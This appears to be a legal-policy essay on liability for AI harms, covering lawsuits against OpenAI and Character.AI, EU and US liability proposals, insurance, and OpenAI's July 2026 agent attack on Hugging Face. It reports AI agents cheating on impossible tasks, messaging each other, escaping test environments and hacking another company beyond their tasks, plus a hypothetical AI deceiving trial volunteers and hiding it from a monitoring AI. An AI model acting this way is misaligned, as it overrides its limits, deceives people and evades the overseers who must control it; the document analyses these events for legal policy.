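Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice law. When a doctor fails to give proper treatment, nobody may know whether it would have saved the patient. Some courts therefore treat the doctor as having deprived the patient of a chance of recovery, and award the full loss multiplied by the probability that the failure caused it. Suppose a proper safeguard would have had a 30 percent chance of preventing a death, and the loss is worth $10 million. Under the normal rule, the family would receive nothing, because they would have to show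 that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the death. Under the loss of chance rule, they would receive $3 million.

The rule would make developers pay some damages in cases they now win, though a court would need evidence for the 30 percent figure. If courts applied the rule consistently, it would also reduce awards to families with stronger evidence. A family that could show a 70 percent chance would get $7 million instead of $10 million.

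Opacity makes proof even harder, but less so for chatbots than for many other AI systems. Nobody can explain exactly why a model wrote a particular sentence, but the user's account often contains the whole conversation, so a jury can read what the chatbot wrote and when. By contrast, a job applicant rejected by an employer's software may not even know that software made the decision. A family may also be able to win a design claim without explaining the model's inner workings if it can show that OpenAI could have added a safeguard that would have stopped the conversation.

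### The cases against OpenAI

*Raine*, brought by the parents of a 16-year-old boy, is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California coordinated twelve cases from several counties and paused them until a judge had been assigned to oversee them all (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family opposed it.

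The plaintiffs' lawyers had described eight of the cases in their request. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. All eight challenge ChatGPT's design, including its memory for intimate details, its human-like show of empathy and its tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. The lawyers argue that these features together made people psychologically dependent on ChatGPT.

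Four of the cases also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Breaking a safety law can count as negligence in itself, in which case the families would not have to argue about what a reasonable developer does. But the word "deliberately" is an obstacle. When a person encourages a suicide, a court can infer intent from their words, whereas if a model produces the same words, the families would presumably have to find intent in a decision by OpenAI's staff.

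A separate federal case arose from a murder-suicide. OpenAI asked the court to pause it while the state cases went ahead, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about. What OpenAI knew about users harming themselves may differ from what it knew about users harming others. If other judges agree, each new type of injury will need its own evidence of what the company knew, and one family's win will help later families less than they might hope.

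State attorneys general have taken another route. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more states did: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states filed separately but coordinated their suits and use the same lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

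Deception is in some ways easier to prove than a defect. The states can compare what OpenAI said about safety with what its staff knew, and should not have to trace one person's death to one design choice. They can also act for people who would never sue. But a company could avoid a deception charge by promising less, without making its chatbot safer.

Tech Justice Law and its partners, who had already filed a dozen private complaints against OpenAI, filed four more on the same day as the states. Bernard and Hendrix say the organisation expects the new cases to join the coordinated California proceeding. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the Superior Court of California that appeal courts had so far decided little in this area. So people can bring these claims, but it is unclear how often they will win or how much they will recover.

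### When the defendant runs out of money

A claimant who wins may still not get paid. Character Technologies filed on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

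Lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company would probably have failed, or needed rescuing, even if nobody had sued. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

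But Character.AI may not have enough money to pay people who win claims against it. The company had more than $50 million in debt and planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Three wrongful-death awards of $10 million each would exceed that bid, and lenders with loans secured on the company's assets are usually paid before people with injury claims. Bankruptcy also halts most lawsuits against a company while the court decides how to divide its assets.

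This is a small example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, so a high valuation does not guarantee that a company can pay for the harm it causes three years later. The threat of damages also does little to deter a company that expects to run out of cash before any trial.

*Garcia* points to a partial remedy. Conway also allowed the claims against Google and Character.AI's two founders to continue. According to Tech Justice Law, Garcia had alleged that Google significantly helped launch and sustain the product while knowing its dangers. If courts hold wealthy partners responsible, victims have someone to collect from, and the partners have a reason to check what they support. This will not help victims of a small developer without such a partner. Lawmakers could require small developers to carry insurance, though that would not cover a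 catastrophe.

### How the European Union changed its law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and was written with software in mind. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, so a company that significantly changes a chatbot in 2027 will come under the new rules.

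Under the European Union's Directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and a developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. As with any product, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which, according to the Directive's preamble, includes foreseeable misuse by groups such as children. The preamble also states that a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by listing every possible side effect, and that it remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

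According to the preamble, "information" is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. OpenAI could argue that a tapering schedule is information too. If the parents in the epilepsy case were suing in Europe, they would answer that ChatGPT is software and that its lack of a safeguard made it defective. Their argument seems better, since an e-book, unlike ChatGPT, does not write a new text for each reader, but courts will have to decide.

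The biggest changes concern evidence. Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the defect is established and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

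If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. A court may not require the victim to explain how the AI system works in order to qualify for this rule. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

European judges had already made defects and causation easier to prove. Chambers' *Defective by design*, a legal guide, describes a 2015 case in which the EU's highest court held that a pacemaker from a group that failed unusually often could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national courts to infer from serious and consistent evidence that a vaccine had caused an injury, even though scientists did not agree that it could. The Directive turns this kind of reasoning into general rules. The rulings support the view that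 courts can adapt, though it took legislation to make the results predictable.

Companies are still not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. This defence could excuse a developer whose model fails in an unforeseeable way. But the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, and it covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and can update it at any time controls it throughout, so after the first reports of a dangerous failure, the company will struggle to claim that the problem was undiscoverable.

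The Directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss, such as a tax penalty after bad advice |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination or invasion of privacy by itself |
| Damage to private property | Property used only for work |
| Loss or corruption of private data | Loss of data used for work |

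If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim for any resulting financial loss, such as the cost of recovering the files. If it deletes a company's customer records, the company has to rely on its contract or another branch of law. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Governments may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, but they don't have to.

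EU directives take effect through national laws, and most governments were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. A directive does not by itself give an individual a claim against a private company, so victims have to rely on the older national law until their parliament acts.

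The drafts also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on excessive difficulty, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith. That would make the presumptions easier to obtain there. The lawyers, whose work is largely defending manufacturers, expect claimants to pick the countries with the most favorable rules.

### The directive that Europe dropped

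In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue over carelessness instead of a defect. Its central idea, according to Herbosch, was that a victim who proved harm and fault could rely on a presumption that the fault caused the harm. This could have helped victims claim for some losses that the product rules leave out, and bring claims against businesses that use AI systems as well as those that make them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

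In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, were divided. Socialists called the withdrawal a mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on the safety of AI systems.

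Neither argument fully addresses the harms that the law leaves uncovered. The new product rules will already treat the developer of a chatbot that injures someone much like the maker of the charger. The harms they don't cover are mostly financial loss, discrimination, damage to businesses and harm from models that companies are still testing. The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it lets regulators investigate and fine companies but does not compensate the people those companies have harmed. Van Sparrentak does want a new law to cover testing and development.

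The division is not purely along party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, is among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in current law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient even for autonomous agents. A narrow law that made it easier to prove claims for losses the product rules don't cover would address the critics' best point without duplicating those rules.

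### Two proposals for American law

Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven and the Institute for Law & AI, thinks American law should be adjusted rather than replaced. In December 2025, he proposed that courts treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect. Courts now tend to treat it as part of the design, so the victim has to argue that the developer could reasonably have done better. Under his proposal, a developer whose bad data caused an injury would be liable no matter how careful it had been. He reasons that the developer chooses the data and nobody else can check it.

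Strict liability for manufacturing defects works well when the training data differ from what the developer intended. Suppose a company orders 100,000 skin photographs labelled by dermatologists, and a contractor mislabels 5,000 of them. The resulting diagnostic tool is like a drug from a contaminated batch, and there is little reason to make an injured patient prove that the company was careless.

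Other cases are harder to classify. Epic's sepsis tool was trained on data that included antibiotic prescriptions, which could count as flawed data or as a poor design decision about which data to use. Whether strict liability applies would depend on that classification, even though the patient's injury is the same either way.

Defects are also hard to define in general-purpose models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text, some of which will always be false. If any error counts as a defect, the developer becomes liable for almost everything that goes wrong. If only serious errors count, courts have to decide how much error is acceptable, which brings back the argument about reasonableness that strict liability was supposed to avoid. Herbosch himself worries that too much liability would discourage useful products, and thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk.

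The proposal would also do little for most of the families now suing OpenAI. They object to features the company chose, such as memory and a human-like manner, which better data would not remove. A victim would also still have to find the bad data and link it to a particular answer, which even the developer often cannot do.

The pacemaker case suggests that judging the model by its results would be more practical. Investigators could ask several chatbots the same thousand questions about stopping medicines. If one gave dangerous answers far more often than the rest, a court could treat that as evidence of a defect without anyone having to search its training data. This evidence would be much easier to gather, but it could not be the only evidence in Europe, where a product is not defective just because a better one exists.

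In September 2025, senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a different proposal, the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would spare claimants the argument about whether a chatbot is a product, which courts might otherwise settle differently from state to state. That would be useful, though *Garcia* and the social media cases show that claimants can often overcome this obstacle already. The bill would help less with proving causation. The parents in the epilepsy case would still have to persuade a jury that their daughter would have kept taking her medicine if ChatGPT had refused to help.

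## Can liability deter harms larger than a company could pay for?

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A large developer can usually pay damages for one death, but a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. As examples of costly disasters, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

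Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $400 million a year would be a bargain for society, but the company would be spending $400 million to save $100 million, so it does not buy it. Other people bear the remaining $900 million of expected loss. (A high share price would not change this much, since investors would sell as soon as the company faced a claim of that size.)

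Larger damages for the catastrophe itself would not help, because the company already stands to lose everything. Most proposed remedies therefore either charge the company before the catastrophe or bring in someone else's money.

### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, cases where an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The award would reflect the catastrophe the company risked as well as the harm that occurred, so courts would charge the company while it can still pay.

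In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug and cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

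Weil would combine these awards with strict liability. Under negligence, a developer only has to follow established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm even if it had been careful, which gives it a reason to look for better methods.

The right award depends on how often near misses happen. The $2 billion in the clinical trial case is enough only if such a deployment always leads to a near miss that reaches court. If it does so one time in ten, the award has to be ten times larger, by the same formula that Shavell uses for injurers who often escape a lawsuit. For the company with $100 billion in assets, punitive damages have to make up the missing $900 million a year:

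| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed | Most the company would spend each year to prevent both harms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $90 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.5% | $180 billion | $600 million |
| 0.1% | $900 billion | $200 million |

The last column leaves out ordinary compensation for the near miss and assumes that courts take everything the company has when it cannot pay the full award. At 0.5 percent, the award is more than the company owns, but the threat of losing $100 billion is still enough to make it buy the $400 million safeguard. Below 0.3 percent, that threat is no longer enough. Very large awards also weaken deterrence against the next risk, because a company that has just paid $90 billion has only $10 billion left to lose.

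The remedy also works only if the same precautions reduce both harms. Suppose the company could prevent every near miss for $50 million a year with a filter that does nothing about the catastrophe. It would buy the filter and avoid the punitive damages. Its expected loss from the catastrophe would again be only $100 million, so it would not buy the $400 million safeguard. In the clinical trial case, the developer might stop the system from lying to volunteers without changing whatever led it to deceive people.

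Weil concedes that near misses may be too rare, or that the cheapest way to prevent them may do little to prevent catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect either. Recent events support him on how often warnings occur. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

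But a near miss leads to punitive damages only if someone can sue. The visa applications were incomplete, so nobody processed them, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. Neither incident caused a loss worth suing over, whatever it implied about larger risks. Anthropic also seems to have discovered the incidents months later, when it reviewed its logs. A developer that could owe $9 billion for a near miss would have a reason not to look for one. Near-miss damages would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to keep records and report incidents.

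American law also makes large punitive damages hard to win. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove in AI cases. Judges are also reluctant to let punitive damages far exceed compensation, because of due process, and in Weil's example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil says state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and that some precedents allow high multiples. But due process is a constitutional right, so a state legislature could not simply remove that limit.

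A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil answers that any policy to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury will know more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. That is true, but the regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate. To justify ordering the $400 million safeguard, it only needs to show that the expected harm exceeds $400 million. A jury needs a specific figure because the award depends on it. An estimate of 0.1 percent would lead to an award of $1 billion, and 0.4 percent would lead to $4 billion.

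Liability is a weak deterrent for some harms. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that lawsuits can do little about AI-written election misinformation, because no individual has a claim. Foreign developers may have few assets that a court can seize, unless countries agree to enforce one another's judgments. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and damages have little influence on officials, who worry more about politics than about costs. Liability also does not reward a company for safety research that its competitors can copy, so Weil would fund that research with prizes and subsidies.

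### Treating AI like dynamite

American courts could impose strict liability without a new statute if they classed advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activity. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School makes this argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (July 2026), comparing AI to blasting with dynamite, where debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Models are getting better at breaking into computers, and their safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain even if everyone takes reasonable care.

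Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be "jointly and severally" liable, meaning a victim can collect the full amount from either. He admits that a court might not agree. Judges have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and an AI agent that steals data may cause neither. He thinks judges could extend the category, especially where an attack on computers leads to physical harm, and that state legislatures could also do so.

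Ryan Calo is more sceptical. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Usefulness doesn't rule out strict liability, since courts apply it to blasting with dynamite, which builders need to dig tunnels. But Calo's prediction seems right for chatbots and office software, which millions of people use without harming anyone. A court would find it easier to impose strict liability on a narrower activity, such as testing a model's hacking skills with few safeguards.

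The Future of Life Institute would have legislatures settle the question. In July 2026 it published a bill for American states to copy, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It counts any of the following as catastrophic:

- at least 100 deaths
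- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within a year

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If one frontier developer had built its model on another's, a victim could collect the full damages from either developer. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the bill would also cancel the contract terms that developers use to pass their liability to smaller businesses.

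Strict liability would make cases easier to win, but a company with $100 billion still couldn't pay more than that. The bill would therefore help most with disasters that cost between about $1 billion and the value of the developer. It would also apply only to harms larger than Weil's near misses. The 100 injured participants in his clinical trial would have to rely on ordinary law, because they would not meet the bill's threshold unless all of them had died.

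### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy its model unless it found a policy it could afford or investors willing to put up the money instead. Weil describes this as partly a form of regulation.

An insurer can charge a company for a risk before anyone is hurt. In the $1 trillion example, a policy that paid out $500 billion after the catastrophe would cost at least $500 million a year, because the insurer should expect to pay out that much on average. If the insurer charged almost nothing to a company with the safeguard, the company would spend $400 million on the safeguard to save about $500 million in premiums.

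Finding an insurer would be difficult. A payout of $500 billion is four times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and an insurer that promised more than it owned would be judgment-proof too. Insurers would probably sell only policies that covered a much smaller share of the loss. If the limit were $50 billion, the premium might be about $50 million, far too little to change the company's decision about the safeguard.

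Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays when things go wrong. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers in other industries have audited their clients, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. But some have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

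Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers who fear a faulty product can buy elsewhere, but the victims of an engineered virus have no such influence over the company that helped create it. He therefore recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, a single mutual, an insurer owned by its clients, would cover the few largest developers, and they could not use their own insurers to get around the rule. He does not expect such a mutual to form unless governments require the insurance.

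A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, so it would have one less reason to charge too little. But its owners would be the companies it was supposed to discipline, and it could block a model's release by refusing to cover it. A government that gave an insurer this power would need some way to check how the insurer used it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in a larger role for insurers. Still, his argument for narrow cover is persuasive, because under a broad requirement most of the money could go to routine claims.

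### Who pays the rest?

In 2025, Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed "shared residual liability", under which the other frontier developers would jointly pay any damages that the responsible company could not. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance, in which competitors help pay a failed insurer's claims.

Suppose there are five developers, each with $100 billion, and one of them could cause the $1 trillion catastrophe. If it did, victims would receive up to $500 billion instead of $100 billion. That company's own expected loss would still be $100 million a year, so it would not buy the $400 million safeguard by itself. But its four competitors would face a combined expected loss of $400 million a year. If they contributed $320 million and the company paid $80 million, all five would be better off.

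That bargain works only if the competitors know about the danger and can check that the company uses the safeguard. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools and agree on audits. Because antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, he suggests an exemption to remove any doubt that this cooperation is legal. He also accepts that courts must be willing to hold the first company liable, since otherwise its competitors have nothing to fear.

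Friedman would base each company's share on its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These track a company's size more closely than its care, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, careless one. To limit moral hazard, the competitors could pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. There may be less money than the example assumes, because investors would probably sell shares in all AI developers if one of them caused a disaster.

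The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 instead limited how much American nuclear operators could owe for an accident and required them to insure themselves up to that limit. The public bears most of the risk above it. A similar cap of $50 billion for AI would cut the example company's expected annual loss from $100 million to $50 million, making it even less willing to buy the safeguard. If the government paid the rest, victims might do better than under ordinary bankruptcy, but prevention would depend on safety rules.

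Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to do the same for AI at any level of capability. This is a strong objection to a liability cap on its own and to relying on detailed safety rules. It is a weaker objection to public compensation, because a government could promise to pay the victims of a catastrophe without limiting what it could later recover from the developer.

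### The case against wider strict liability

Mark Geistfeld, a professor at New York University School of Law, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Many injured people already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If companies have to insure against the same injuries, they will pass on the cost in higher prices, and their customers will pay for cover twice.

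Suppose an AI product with a million users injures 100 of them a year, at a cost of $50,000 each. Under strict liability, the company buys insurance for the full $5 million. If legal and administrative costs equal the payments to victims, it has to raise its price by $10 per user a year. Users pay $10 million more and get back $5 million, mostly for costs their health insurance already covered. They are worse off unless the rule also makes the product safe enough to make up the difference.

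Geistfeld's objection is a good reason to be careful about strict liability for ordinary injuries. It is much weaker for catastrophes, where liability is mainly meant to prevent harm and many victims would never have used the product. This difference supports a threshold like the one in the Future of Life Institute's bill, although the bill's exact figures are debatable.

Open-weight developers have a different complaint, which is that they cannot recall copies of their models and may earn no money from them to pay for insurance. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for harm other businesses cause with its model may prefer to sell the finished service itself.

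The bill would make open-weight developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after they release a model, including those caused by models that other people derive from it. It applies only to developers that have used more than about 10^26 operations in a training run, and it exempts universities, so most open-source projects would be unaffected. Five years of liability might be enough to stop the few developers it covers from releasing a model.

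Whether that would be a loss depends on the model. Weil thinks developers should bear the risks they create, and that governments should reward public benefits with subsidies rather than by excusing the harm. This works as long as someone pays the subsidies. The rule would also do little about models from foreign companies with no assets in the United States, and it could give those companies a larger share of the open-weight market.

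### The argument over replacing regulation

In September 2026, some opponents of AI regulation began to present liability as an alternative to it. The investor Joe Lonsdale argued in an interview that companies should pay for the damage their AI does and that regulation was the wrong approach. Another investor, David Sacks, shared the interview online. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agreed about liability but disagreed that it should replace regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, points out that commercial aviation has and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, medicines and finance also have government standards, independent checks and incident reporting as well as liability.

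Marcus had already debated the question with Senator Josh Hawley in May 2023. Hawley told a Senate hearing that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take ten years or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit works sooner, which is also Weil's reasoning. By 2026 Hawley supported both liability and regulation, according to Marcus.

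In *The Real AI Fear*, the columnist Andy Kessler (2026) still considers liability much more effective. He gives the example of BMW and Mercedes, which had German approval for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but paused them in 2026. The companies cited costs, but Kessler suspects the real reason was that a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash, whereas with a less automated car it would blame the driver.

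If Kessler is right, the example shows that liability can stop companies from selling a product, as well as make them improve it. But carmakers can pay for car crashes, so the example supports liability for harms that companies can pay for, where it already works best. It provides little evidence about a harm ten times larger than the company's assets.

The left-wing economist Dean Baker prefers the courts for a more practical reason. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) agrees that sensible regulation would be desirable but doubts that the officials now running federal departments would provide it. State prosecutors and private lawyers can act without them. Baker deliberately leaves out human extinction and focuses on accidents such as a hacked traffic system or a bank that loses its records. He has a strong case on those accidents, as the states'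 lawsuits against OpenAI suggest. He also wants executives to face the possibility of prison.

Developers disagree about how liable they should be. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). At the 2023 hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought people could already sue the company under other laws, and that clearer laws on AI would be good.

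Hawley invited Altman to another hearing, held on 30 September 2026, about attacks by AI agents. Altman did not attend, and OpenAI said it received the invitation only the Friday before. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley called for companies to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Most other Republicans on the panel emphasized staying ahead of China more, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews.

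Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing consumer-protection and tort law could already address part of the problem, but he wanted Congress to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. He also proposed letting victims of cyberattacks by AI agents sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

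At about the same time, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, as Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. A week later, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Neither has become law.

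The senators' bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover companies whose agents hack into computers, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This is closer to negligence than to strict liability, so a company that followed accepted practice could still avoid paying. But the bill also includes criminal penalties, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison. If a harm exceeded the company's assets, the threat of prison might deter executives more than damages would, provided that prosecutors could link a particular executive to the missing precautions.

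## What did existing law do when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

The hearings and bills of autumn 2026 followed a July attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In some ways this was an easy case for existing law. OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, the victim was a business that could hire lawyers, and OpenAI could presumably pay for the damage. But no person had ordered the attack, nobody at OpenAI had intended one, and OpenAI had not sold the agents to a customer.

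### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its technical report, OpenAI says it disabled some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet. A research model used only inside the company carried out much of what followed, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI began the test on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep separate. Some received impossible tasks by mistake and started looking for ways to cheat. They found they could exchange messages, and about 1,200 agents had done so by 13 July. About 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which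 started on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks but joined it anyway.

Hugging Face seems to have noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But OpenAI writes in its report that it detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated, so a court may have to establish the order of events. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July.

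Most of the possible legal claims depend on what OpenAI knew. In late May, before the attack, OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

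### Hacking laws and the question of intent

Two days after the announcement, the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In October, lawyers were still debating whether prosecutors could charge anyone.

The obvious law to use is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must show that the defendant entered a computer without permission or went beyond the permission they had, and that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not bring such a charge under the current law.

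Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who testified to the Senate in September, said that the published accounts of the attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit at work, because an employee is a person with their own knowledge and intentions. The agents' records contain something like that knowledge, since some agents reasoned that the attack was outside their task. But a court cannot convict an agent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack while it was happening.

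Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks companies can no longer use this defence. The first developer whose agents hacked someone could say it had not known they were capable of it, but after several such attacks no developer can. This is a good argument that developers are now careless if they do not prepare for such attacks. It is less convincing as proof of a crime, because a developer may know that one test in a thousand will end in a break-in without knowing that its agents are breaking into a particular computer today.

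Congress could lower the standard, as the senators' AI Agent Accountability Act would do for developers that should have known their agents could hack. Bailey doubts that changing the law would necessarily help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Requiring knowledge also protects people who enter a system by accident. A narrow duty for companies that build or test agents would keep that protection for everyone else.

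### The first private suit

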